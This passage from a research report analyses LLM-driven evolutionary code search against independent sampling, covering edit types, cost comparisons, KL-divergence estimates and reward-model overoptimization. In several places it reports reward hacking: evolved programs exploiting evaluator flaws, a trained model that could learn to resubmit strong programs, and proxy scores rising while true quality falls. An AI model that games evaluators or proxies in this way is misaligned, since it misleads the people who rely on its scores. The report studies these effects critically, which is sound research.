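These rankings affect how much weight to give other comparisons. *CodeEvolve* (2025), for instance, reports that its open system beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets, but a different number of runs might change the order. The rankings by Oved and colleagues are also uncertain, because with all 40 runs, each strategy's "expected" best score is the score of one program, and another 40 runs might produce a different winner.

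### Which edits raise the score

Pelleriti and colleagues looked inside the curves by classifying more than 10,000 edits from their 121 runs. A language model assigned each edit to one or more of nine categories:

| Category | Example from the runs |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Changing the cooling rate in simulated annealing |
| Local refinement | Adding a bonus to an existing scoring rule |
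| Architectural change | Replacing a scan of many options with a formula |
| Composition | Adding a second kind of move to a search |
| Efficiency | Sorting only the part of a list that matters |
| Bug fix | Checking whether an earlier step failed |
| Pruning | Deleting a final optimisation phase |
| Refactor | Moving a definition without changing what the code does |
| External dependency | Importing a library for gradient-based optimisation |

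Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit. Edits involving external dependencies were the most likely to raise a program's score, with an odds ratio of 3.58, followed by efficiency edits at 1.61 and architectural changes at 1.55. If other edits raised the score 20% of the time, these ratios would correspond to success rates of about 47%, 29% and 28%.

The highest ratio, for external dependency, is the least reliable because it rests on 104 edits and this was the only category where the model's labels failed a check against a person's. Tuning was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among edits in general, so it was not wasted effort.

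Many edits reversed earlier ones. In one OpenEvolve run, the search changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value a few rounds later, then deleted and restored it again. Across all the runs, deleted lines that came back typically did so after five rounds, and in 118 of the 121 runs, deleted lines came back more often as the run went on.

Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much of the progress came from constants alone. They took programs from the middle of runs, froze their structure and tuned a few constants with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next settings. With only 24 evaluations per program, this improved 22 of 36 programs. In 13 of 15 comparisons, it matched or beat the best score of the entire evolutionary run. On one Heilbronn task, the evolutionary run finished at 0.521, while tuning an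 intermediate program raised that program's score to 0.886. The evolutionary curve had levelled off far below what its own programs could achieve with better constants. Bayesian optimisation is itself an iterated search, so the result is evidence against using a language model to adjust constants but not against iteration.

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether the jumps were luck. For each of 36 programs that had set a new best score, they sent the original prompt to a model ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran, but their scores were typically only 76% of the original's. The team takes this to mean that the gains are broadly reproducible. That seems too generous, because the ratio compares whole scores, not gains. In one case the repeats scored 96% of the original, yet the team describes them as having reverted to the parent program. Many of the jumps were probably lucky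 draws that the archive then preserved.

The team rescored 30 runs on the private contest tests. Nine had improved, nine had got worse despite higher public scores, and 12 hadn't changed.

### Training the model during the search

The language model stays the same in all the runs above. Some recent systems also train the model on its own attempts, using reinforcement learning to make the kinds of edits that earned high scores more likely in later rounds. Gains can then accumulate in the model as well as in the archive.

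*ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that a single open model with only 8 billion parameters improved the best known results on circle packing and one of the autocorrelation problems. Its circle program finds its best packing in about three seconds, compared with about 75 seconds for a program that ShinkaEvolve found using six larger models. The training also helped on other problems, so the model seems to have learned something about improving programs in general. The system needs a penalty for resubmitting earlier strong programs, because a model rewarded for high scores could otherwise learn to repeat those programs.

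*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) trains its model separately on each problem and doesn't need it to do well on any other. It reports new best results on almost every problem tested, and significant improvements over ThetaEvolve with the same model and computing budget. It attributes these results to its training objective and its method of choosing which attempts to build on.

Better final scores don't show whether training changes the shape of the curve. A trained model might make larger gains early and then level off just as soon. A more direct test would compare how often proposals beat the current best program early and late in a run. With a fixed model, that rate normally falls as the best score rises. If training kept it from falling, the search would come much closer to steady accumulation.

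## Evolutionary search against independent sampling at equal cost

Researchers test whether an evolutionary search was worth running by generating independent programs on the same budget and comparing the best results, since a rising progress curve doesn't show this. The outcome depends partly on how they measure the budget.

### What a proposal costs

An evolutionary proposal uses more tokens than a fresh sample because its prompt includes earlier programs, and this material grows during the run. Some systems also make extra model calls to retry failed edits or adjust their strategy.

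Oved and colleagues used the logs of their 600 runs to measure how many tokens each method needs per program. One proposal used 23,000 tokens on average with OpenEvolve, 27,000 with EvoX and 34,000 with AdaEvolve. A fresh sample used between 4,000 and 6,000, depending on the task. Averaged over the five tasks, a proposal used 5.7 times as many tokens as a sample, so a comparison with equal numbers of programs gives evolution a much larger token budget.

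Token counts are also an imperfect measure of cost, because most of the extra tokens are in the prompt, and providers usually charge much less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes. In the experiments by Gideoni and colleagues, $25 to $30 usually bought either 2,000 fresh programs or 1,200 programs written with three earlier ones in the prompt, so a program of the second kind cost only about 1.7 times as much. Independent sampling finishes sooner. The two simple methods in that study took one to three hours per problem, while the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

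### Fifteen comparisons at equal tokens

For each of five tasks, Oved and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write 8,000 programs from the task description alone. After removing programs that exploited flaws in the evaluators, they compared the best sampled program with the best evolved program at equal token counts, up to a maximum of 28 to 48 million. Removing the exploits cut AdaEvolve's apparent fivefold lead on transaction scheduling to 2%.

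The table gives the best evolved score divided by the best independent score, as a range over the three evolutionary strategies.

| Task | Equal number of programs | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolution outperformed independent sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs of task and strategy, and sampling was slightly ahead on one. Evolution outperformed sampling by 23% to 28% on the other three pairs, all on the Heilbronn task.

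Correcting the budget lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07, although sampling got about six times as many attempts. Six times as many draws add only about 1.8 nats of selection pressure, and sampling had already levelled off on most tasks. The last doubling of the sampling budget raised the best score by 3.63% on Cloudcast, by 1.37% on Heilbronn and by less than 0.5% on the other three tasks. The evolutionary curves were still rising, and the comparison covered only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs, so Oved and colleagues call their margins lower bounds. That is reasonable for somewhat larger budgets, but it assumes the curves would have kept rising.

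Evolution's 4% lead over independent sampling on circle packing is large for that task. No known packing scores above 2.636, so the best independent program scored about 2.55 at most, close to the hand-made packing's 2.541. The record is only 3.7% above the hand-made packing, and with their full budgets, EvoX and AdaEvolve came within 0.001 of it. Oved and colleagues' conclusion that a fresh sample is almost as good as evolution on every task except Heilbronn is therefore misleading for circle packing.

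With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution beat independent sampling by 17% to 26% on Heilbronn and by 1% to 7% on circle packing, much as before. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team tried only on the three systems tasks, it won by 53% to 59% on Cloudcast, 15% to 25% on transaction scheduling, and 6% to 15% on PRISM. On Cloudcast, the two methods had been roughly level when they used GPT-5 mini.

### Earlier programs without selection

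An evolved program differs from a fresh one because its prompt contains earlier programs and because the search chose those programs for their scores. Only the choice by score is selection pressure. The comparison by Oved and colleagues can't separate the two effects because the prompts for its independent programs contained no earlier programs.

Gideoni and colleagues tested a method that comes close to separating them. Their "sequential conditioned sampling" generates 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran successfully, regardless of score, and puts them in the prompt for the next 20. After ten generations it starts from scratch.

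The method still applies a little selection, because it discards programs that crash and includes the three programs' scores in the prompt, so the model can concentrate on the best. If the model always built only on the best of the three, that would add at most 0.43 nats per generation. Most of any advantage over independent sampling should therefore come from context.

The team gave this method, independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve $20 each on nine mathematical problems. The simple methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ShinkaEvolve could also use two cheaper Gemini models. All three methods reached the same score on two problems. The table shows the other seven.

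| Problem | Better score | Independent | Random earlier programs | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle | Higher | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 |
| First autocorrelation | Lower | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.522 |
| Second autocorrelation | Higher | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 |
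| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 438 | 438 | 402 |

Including the two ties, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Some of these wins provide little evidence about how to reach a record. In the kissing problem, for example, the goal is to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one so that they all touch it. Mathematicians already knew an arrangement of 592, far more than any of the three methods found.

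Adding random earlier programs as context improved on independent sampling in four cases and did worse in two. On Heilbronn, context alone produced a larger gain than the full ShinkaEvolve system. Context may therefore explain much of the large Heilbronn margins that Oved and colleagues found. On circle packing, context closed about 98% of the gap between independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve.

By contrast, on the second autocorrelation problem, the flat-top task that AlphaEvolve also worked on, context closed only about a quarter of the gap. Selection probably accounts for much of the rest, although ShinkaEvolve also differs in its models, prompts and way of editing files.

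Context can help without selection if a model tends to improve whatever it is shown. Seeing a working program helps it avoid repeating basic mistakes, and three programs may contain ideas it can combine. If the average edit is better than the program it started from, scores can rise over ten generations with no selection by score. In the hill-climbing models earlier in this report, the average edit was assumed to be no better than its parent, so all progress came from selection.

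The results are also sensitive to tuning. An earlier version of *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Tang and colleagues) reported that independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight problems instead of four. The team adjusted ShinkaEvolve for the later version because it wasn't competitive at its default settings, and this adjustment may explain the change. The budget allowed only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have decided some of the close results.

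The team also tested the same methods on ten machine-learning contests, with 24 hours for each. New programs almost never ran at the first attempt, so the team let both simple methods debug their code. Sequential sampling then beat independent sampling on seven contests. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such contests, on six contests, and independent sampling did so on three. Seeing working code probably helps more when most new code fails.

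### Selection with a program always in the prompt

Beck and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of selection. In their independent method, the model edits the same starting program every time, while in their hill climb it edits the best program so far. Both prompts contain one program, so the main difference is whether new edits build on earlier improvements.

They compared the methods on three problems, using a different open model for each and three runs per method. Both methods got the same number of model responses:

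- **Circle packing (12,800 responses).** Only versions of the hill climb reached the top scores.
- **Sums and differences of sets (38,400 responses).** The methods showed no significant difference, and each had a run that reached the same best score.
- **Erdős's minimum overlap (5,120 responses).** Hill climbing with 512 edits per round did best. Independent edits had a high average, but none of their runs matched its best result.

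The team didn't compare token use. Each prompt contains one program, so token use should be much closer than in the experiments by Oved and colleagues, unless the best program grows much longer than the original.

Selection now seems to matter a great deal in circle packing, whereas Gideoni and colleagues found that context was nearly enough. The difference may be partly due to how much computation each program could do. Gideoni and colleagues let a program run for up to five minutes, while Beck and colleagues stopped it after five seconds, with a second check of ten seconds if it passed. A program with five minutes can do much of the numerical optimisation itself, which leaves less for the outer search. Beck and colleagues found that raising their limit from five to 20 seconds could improve results a lot. Their model for this problem, gpt-oss-20b, was also probably weaker than Gemini 2.5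 Pro.

The sets problem shows how iteration can fail. The starting program considered only whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets may contain numbers in the millions. In Beck and colleagues' main experiment, the best score was 1.1095, which the hill climb reached in its second round. In Gideoni and colleagues' tests, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve also finished at 1.1095, while independent programs written from scratch reached 1.1237. The evolutionary searches may all have settled on the same kind of small set. When Beck and colleagues removed the starting code, told a different model that the best solution was large and sparse, and gave each program more time, their hill climb reached 99% of AlphaEvolve's 1.1584.

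On Erdős's problem, they also tried many of the features that evolutionary systems add to a hill climb. They kept several good programs instead of one, mixed in random or dissimilar programs, showed the model several programs at once, and ran separate subpopulations. None of these gave a significant advantage, though with three runs per method they could easily have missed a small one.

### When each test takes eight GPUs

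Prompt length has much less effect on total compute when testing each candidate takes a lot of compute. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models propose ways to train a small language model faster. A system turned each idea into code and trained the small model with it for 25 minutes on eight GPUs, or about 3.3 GPU-hours per idea. Equal numbers of ideas therefore take nearly the same compute, however long the prompts are. Yang (2026) also presents this line of work in a doctoral dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI*.

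The search starts with a first round of 80 independent ideas. In the second round, half of the prompts instruct the model to write variants of ideas that beat the baseline. The other half include randomly chosen earlier ideas and instruct it to propose something different. Later rounds use a larger share of prompts for variants. Using GPT-5, Si and colleagues compared the first three rounds with the best of 80, 160 and 240 independent ideas. The two methods performed about equally in the first round, and the search was clearly ahead from the second round on.

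Selection can't have accumulated much after one round. The variants benefited from selection, but every new prompt also contained earlier ideas, and the model could learn what others had tried even from the random ones. The comparison shows that feedback from experiments helped, but not how much of the gain came from choosing the better ideas. It also appears to rest on a single search.

The four studies hold different things constant, so the same word, "sampling", refers to different baselines:

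| Comparison | Equal cost measured in | What the iterated search adds |
|---|---|---|
| Oved and colleagues | Tokens | Context and selection |
| Gideoni and colleagues, sequential against independent | Dollars | Mostly context |
| Gideoni and colleagues, ShinkaEvolve against sequential | Dollars | Selection and other features |
| Beck and colleagues | Model responses | Mostly selection |
| Si and colleagues | Ideas tested | Context and selection |

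A cleaner experiment would give one model the same number of tokens in each of three conditions, where the prompt contains a fixed program, random earlier programs, or the best earlier programs. None of the four studies did this.

### Where iteration pays

Oved and colleagues think that evolution wins on Heilbronn because the task has a long path of improvements, so editing a good program keeps improving it. They didn't measure the length of that path, and two results suggest that it isn't very long. Sequential sampling reached 0.0365 on Heilbronn with at most ten generations before each restart. In Oved and colleagues' study of width and depth, extra rounds stopped helping before round 200 on both mathematical tasks.

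How far fresh samples fall short of what is achievable may matter more, and that depends on the model as well as the task. On Heilbronn, evolution led by at least 23% with GPT-5 mini, but ShinkaEvolve led independent samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 7%. On Cloudcast, changing the model turned a near tie into a lead of more than 50%. All four studies used models from 2025, so the gaps may be different sizes with current models.

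A large gap isn't enough, because edits also have to produce partial gains that later edits can build on. On the kissing problem, all the methods were far from the record, yet ShinkaEvolve did worst. Erdős's overlap problem and the second autocorrelation problem seem to allow such gains, since the solution to each is a function made of many steps whose heights a program can adjust a little at a time. ShinkaEvolve clearly beat both simple methods on the second autocorrelation problem. In the tests by Beck and colleagues, hill climbing led on Erdős's problem, as it did on circle packing, but the gap between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling on Erdős's problem was only 0.0001.

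Some ties occur simply because every method reaches the same ceiling. One of the two exact ties in the $20 comparison came from an uncertainty inequality, a limit on how narrow a function and its Fourier transform can both be. The standard version requires choosing only three numbers. All three methods reached 0.3521 (lower is better), as did AlphaEvolve.

Gideoni and colleagues showed that this ceiling came from how experts had formulated the problem. They allowed more terms in the function and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. All three methods then reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget. AlphaEvolve had improved the earlier bound by about 0.0002, so changing the search space produced a gain about twenty times as large.

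They argue that if experts have already made a problem easy to search, an elaborate evolutionary system may be unnecessary. The experiment supports this for the uncertainty inequality, but they reformulated only that one problem, and the methods had already tied on it before the change. Their argument doesn't explain why ShinkaEvolve did so much better on the second autocorrelation problem, where all the methods also used a search space designed by experts.

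Results can also level off below the best achievable score, as the few better AdaEvolve runs on PRISM showed. Si and colleagues found that searches with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early, while those with Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving. The best idea from Opus 4.5 cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, compared with a human record of 2.1 minutes.

### No best way to iterate

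Even if iteration suits a task, it isn't clear which kind to use. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared 30 "harnesses", the rules for choosing which earlier programs a search builds on. They tested four open models on three problems, for 12 combinations, and generated more than 3.1 million programs. Their baseline was a plain hill climb with the same number of programs. They had no independent-sampling baseline, so their results can be used to compare forms of iteration but don't show whether iteration was better than independent sampling.

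The best harness was a hill climb that picked a random earlier program as the parent 20% of the time. With a single harness, an advantage that large would arise by chance about 2.3% of the time. Correcting for the 30 harnesses tested raised that probability to 67.8%, so the lead could easily be luck. Full versions of OpenEvolve ranked last. Their prompts contain more programs, so a comparison by tokens would probably have made them look worse.

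Gupta and colleagues therefore suggest starting several harnesses and dropping the weak ones. Their best schedule started 12 runs and cut them to five, two and one at the quarter, half and three-quarter marks, which adds up to the equivalent of five full runs. In simulations based on the recorded runs, this schedule averaged 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five plain hill climbs and 82.49% for five runs of one randomly chosen harness. About 1.2 of the 1.4 points gained over hill climbing came from the Heilbronn task. With the largest model, the choice of strategy changed the average score by about four points on Heilbronn and by less than one on circle packing and the second autocorrelation problem.

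The schedule relies on early scores predicting final ones. Halfway through, the rank correlation between the two was above 0.70 for 11 of the 12 combinations and 0.65 for the other. Some correlation is automatic, because the final best score is the highest from the whole run, including the first half. Runs consisting only of independent draws from one source would have a rank correlation of 0.60 at the halfway mark if no scores tied. An early lead therefore helps decide which run to continue, but most of its predictive power could exist even if gains did not accumulate.

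## Measuring how far search has moved from the base model

Comparing methods at equal compute shows which one finds the better program, but the base model might still write that program occasionally. To know whether an iterated search has left the base model's usual range, we need to estimate how improbable its result was before the search began. This takes one line of arithmetic for best-of-n, but for an evolutionary run there are only approximate methods, each with serious faults.

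### Why an evolutionary run has no formula

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns an output y when no two outputs have the same score. Let F be the share of the base model's attempts that score no higher than y, and F⁻ the share that score strictly lower. Then

P(y) = Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ.

This applies the earlier rank calculation to a single output. Only the rank of y matters, so the usual formula for the KL divergence depends on n alone.

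In an evolutionary run, the probability of the final program depends on everything that came before it. For a hill climb, write S(y | x) for the probability that a round starting from incumbent x ends with y. After t rounds,

P_t(y) = Σ P_(t−1)(x) · S(y | x),

where the sum runs over every program x that could have been the incumbent. Nobody could list all those programs, and a run shows only one path through them. If the system keeps an archive, x has to stand for the whole archive.

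The KL divergence can also be written as a difference between two averages over the search's results:

KL = (average of −ln B(y)) − (average of −ln P(y)).

B(y) is the base model's probability of writing y from the task description alone. A researcher can compute the first average if the model's token probabilities are available. The second average is the entropy of the results, and estimating it directly would take enough runs for the same programs to appear repeatedly. Entropy can't be negative, so the first average is an upper limit on the divergence.

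### The unselected chain and the fresh draw

The earlier model runs 100 rounds of best-of-ten, with edits that vary as much as fresh draws. If one point is one standard deviation of fresh draws' scores, each round's best edit gains 1.539 points on average, with a variance of 0.344. The score after 100 rounds is therefore close to normally distributed, with a mean of m = 153.9 and a standard deviation of s = 5.87.

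The KL divergence of that distribution from a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation r is

KL = ln(r/s) + (s² + m²)/(2r²) − 1/2.

The search results can sensibly be compared with either the same chain of 100 edits without selection, whose final scores have a standard deviation of 10, or a single fresh draw from the base model, whose score has a standard deviation of 1.

| Compared with | Calculation | KL (nats) |
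|---|---|---|
| 100 edits without selection | 0.5 + 118.6 − 0.5 | about 119 |
| One fresh draw | −1.8 + 11,856 − 0.5 | about 11,900 |

The gain is 15.4 standard deviations of the unselected chain's scores, or 154 standard deviations of the fresh draws' scores. The divergence grows with the square of the gain in standard deviations, so it is about 100 times as large when measured against the fresh draws.

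Selection added 119 nats, which is within the 140 nats that the per-round bound allows over 100 rounds. The claim about extreme outputs concerns how surprising the result would be as a single answer, so the relevant figure for that claim is 11,900 nats.

Edits move a search away from the base model even without selection. In this model, the unselected chain ends 47 nats from a fresh draw, but its average score does not rise. A large distance from the base model is therefore not evidence of strong selection.

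These numbers assume that successive edits keep moving further from the starting point. Suppose instead that each edit loses 10% of the incumbent's lead on average and adds just enough variation to keep an unselected chain as spread out as fresh draws. The unselected chain and a fresh draw then have the same distribution. With best-of-ten selection, the search levels off at 6.7 standard deviations above the mean, and after 100 rounds its distribution is 23 nats from theirs.

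Gurkan and colleagues had language models produce chains of 300 successive edits without selection. Of the 150 chains in their main experiment, 71% visited fewer than 100 different programs. With most prompts, new programs appeared during the first 50 to 100 edits and then became rare. These results give little support to the idea of steady outward drift. But with the most exploratory prompt, new programs kept appearing at a nearly constant rate, and 30 repeated chains averaged 269 different programs.

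A chain that keeps revisiting the same programs may still be outside the base model's usual range. Suppose it ends up alternating between two programs, each of which a fresh request would produce once in a million tries. It then stays 13 nats from a fresh draw however long it runs. Gurkan and colleagues counted programs and measured the edits between them, but these measurements can't show how far, in nats, the chains were from fresh draws.

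### The probability of the final program

The most direct measure is the probability that the base model assigns to the final program. A researcher gives the model only the task description, feeds it the program token by token, and adds up −ln of each token's probability. This takes about as much computation as running the model over the program once.

Most of the total reflects length. If fresh programs average 0.3 nats per token, a 1,000-token program will total about 300 nats without any search. The total is informative only when compared with the totals for fresh programs of similar length.

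Xu and colleagues use this comparison to argue that merging answers can produce ones that ordinary sampling rarely does. Let H be the average of −ln B(y) over fresh answers of T tokens. They define a "typical shell" of answers whose −ln B(y) lies within ε·T of H, for some small ε. Under certain assumptions about how tokens depend on each other, the chance that a fresh answer falls outside the shell shrinks exponentially with T. An answer spliced together from parts of independent answers can fall outside it much more easily. They present this as intuition, not formal theory, and note that being outside the shell doesn't make an answer correct.

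The shell suggests a practical test, because a program well outside it almost certainly didn't come from independent sampling. Best-of-n can make any kind of output at most n times as likely, so if a fresh program falls outside the shell once in 10^12 tries, a program chosen by best-of-1,000 does so at most once in 10^9.

A program inside the shell could still be an extreme output. The best of a trillion freshly sampled programs may have ordinary token probabilities, because its score is what makes it rare. The test detects unusual text, so it can miss a program that is exceptionally good or one that exploits the evaluator in ordinary-looking code.

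The distance is also hard to measure because one algorithm can be written in many ways, and the probability of one version is a poor guide to their total probability. If a program has a million equally likely versions, counting only one overstates the distance by 13.8 nats. If the model reasons before it answers, the probability of the program alone is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it.

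*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proposes an estimator for best-of-n that uses n and ε, the base model's probability for the winning output. It corrects the usual formula when n·ε is far above 1, where the estimate is close to ln(1/ε). With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 draws, it gives 4.6 nats, while the formula gives 5.9. In tests with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the formula was already loose at about 20 draws for questions with predictable answers, such as the capital of France. The estimator relies on the exact distribution of best-of-n, so it can't be used for an evolutionary run.

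### Counting the draws needed to match

Another approach uses only the score, not the text. It draws fresh programs until one scores at least as high as the search's result. As before, if a share w of fresh programs score that high, those programs lie ln(1/w) nats from the base model.

The researcher doesn't need to know w. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that if the first match comes on draw M, then

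1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1)

is an unbiased estimate of ln(1/w). A match on draw 1,000 gives 7.5 nats. When matches are rare, one such estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 nats, and averaging four attempts halves it.

Any search that always reaches the score must diverge from the base model by at least ln(1/w) nats. The average of −ln B(y) over the returned programs gives an upper limit, which may be far above the lower one. If one fresh program in a billion matches the score and the returned programs average 300 nats, the divergence is between 21 and 300 nats.

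The obvious fault is that no draw may match. If N draws all fail, we can be 95% confident that w is below about 3/N, which shows only that the divergence is at least ln(N/3). In the experiments by Oved and colleagues, none of 8,000 fresh circle-packing programs came close to evolution's best score of 2.636. This puts the divergence at 7.9 nats or more, but can't distinguish 10 nats from 10,000.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) shows how early independent sampling can stall. It used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write programs that control mobile networks, with 64 proposals per run and ten runs per method. The evolutionary searches kept improving with more proposals, while direct prompting gained little after the first few. Even if none of the 640 programs from direct prompting had matched the evolved ones, this would establish only that search had moved at least 5.4 nats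 from the base model.

The count also depends on what the fresh prompt contains. Gideoni and colleagues included a useful function in one prompt, and 1,000 independent programs sampled from it were enough to match evolution's circle-packing score. Measured from that prompt, the score is probably within about 7 nats. A report of drift therefore has to state which prompt defines the base model.

### Estimating the probability in stages

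Multilevel splitting could estimate much smaller probabilities than counting draws can. As *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) explains, the method writes one tiny probability as a product of larger ones, so the nats from each stage add up to the total.

The method requires moves that preserve the base model's distribution, which ordinary requests for an improved program don't do. One move that does is to pick a cut-off point without looking at the program, keep everything before it, and have the base model write a new ending.

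If one move per program were enough, a search with 1,000 programs per stage that kept a tenth of them each time would need about 10,000 programs to cover a distance of 23 nats and about five million to cover 11,900 nats. In practice, the openings of programs would probably change too slowly, because replacing an early line means rewriting everything after it. Large jumps in score are another problem. If one program in 100,000 makes the next jump, a stage of 1,000 programs will usually contain none that do.

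Researchers have tried related methods on language models, but for much simpler events. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares four such methods. Two use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution q that triggers the rare output more often than the original distribution p does. It then weights each success by p(x)/q(x), so the estimate is correct on average. The other two extrapolate from the model's activations.

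*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies splitting to those activations. It estimates how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice, for probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9, or 11.5 to 20.7 nats. Importance sampling often found no successes for the rarest tokens and returned zero, which would imply an infinite distance. The best earlier activation method tended to overestimate the probabilities, which would make distances look too small. When the scoring penalized over- and underestimates about equally, splitting beat that method on one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model.

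Splitting assumed a fitted distribution of activations, and any mismatch with the real distribution biases its estimates. The models were also tiny and the event was a single token, so the results don't show that the method would work for a complete program.

### Distances between programs

Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Embedding distance compares lists of numbers that a model computes to represent what each text means. Both take little compute, and neither requires the base model's probabilities.

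Edit distances have no fixed relation to probability. Renaming a variable throughout a program can produce a large edit distance without changing what the program does, while changing one sign can ruin it. Two programs sampled fresh from the base model may differ from each other more than either differs from the result of a long search. Interpreting an edit distance therefore requires, at a minimum, knowing how far apart fresh samples usually are.

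Gurkan and colleagues measured the length of each step by the edit distance between successive programs. Siper and colleagues instead measured how much each step changed behaviour, across 252 evolutionary searches for trading rules. They found that edits made in plain language preserved more of the parent's fitness when the change in behaviour was small or moderate. Measuring behaviour is better for telling whether an edit had any effect. Neither measure gives the total distance from the base model, because many large steps can lead back to the start.

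No one appears to have published an estimate, by any of these measures, of how far a long evolutionary run ended from its base model. Comparisons with independent sampling give lower limits of a few nats. The figures of 119 and 11,900 come from an invented model.

### What reinforcement learning showed about KL

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so its drift is easier to measure. The trained model and the original model each assign a probability to every answer the trained model writes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, used these probabilities to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Its language models are now old, but the experiment is still a good guide to what KL divergence can and can't compare.

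Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs, then optimised answers against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

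With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the average gold score followed two different curves:

- **Best-of-n:** R = d·(α − β·d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R = d·(α − β·ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The curve then predicted new results well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The curve for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

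With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score on the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 draws. It returns to its starting value at 25 nats, or about 200 billion draws.

The curves show averages over many questions, and individual cases were erratic. One question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Of ten answers, the one a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

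Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data generally allowed higher gold scores. Making the answering model larger had less effect on overoptimization. Answering models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold score eventually fell. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent normal noise, the expected gold gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

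(variance of gold) / (variance of gold + variance of noise).

If true quality and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of every gain in proxy score is real, however high the score goes. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline in true quality to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence from the base model than best-of-n did, both to raise the gold score and to overoptimize it. The divergence of best-of-n grows roughly with ln n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, each update starts from the model that the previous update produced, and the divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. In the normal model, the hill climb's divergence from a fresh draw also grows approximately with the square of the number of rounds, because the score rises by a similar amount each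 round and the divergence depends on the square of the total rise.

For this reason, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimise. A model's KL divergence can rise without its score rising, as with the search that always returned comments in Latin. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding few nats.

The warning holds even for two methods that only draw independent samples. Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats and loses to a fresh draw about once in 1,000 comparisons. Drawing until an answer reaches the top thousandth also takes 1,000 draws on average. The formulas in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* give this second method a KL divergence of 6.9 nats and about one loss in 2,000 comparisons. It wins more often than best-of-1,000, but best-of-n has the better win rate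 at equal KL divergence.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found the same rise and fall of quality under three methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. The win rate typically rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Some of the runs that were allowed to drift furthest peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

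The reinforcement-learning curve from 2022 fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the same form as the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The hump seems to be more general than either formula, and we can't tell from the curve's shape which kind of optimisation produced it.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n agreed much more closely when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning at first needed a somewhat higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n. The proxy score is also the only quantity that every search already records, so it is the easier scale for comparing an evolutionary run with independent sampling. Gao and colleagues didn't test any iterated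 search at run time, and they listed beam search among the methods still to be studied.

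## Whether iteration decides when outputs become extreme

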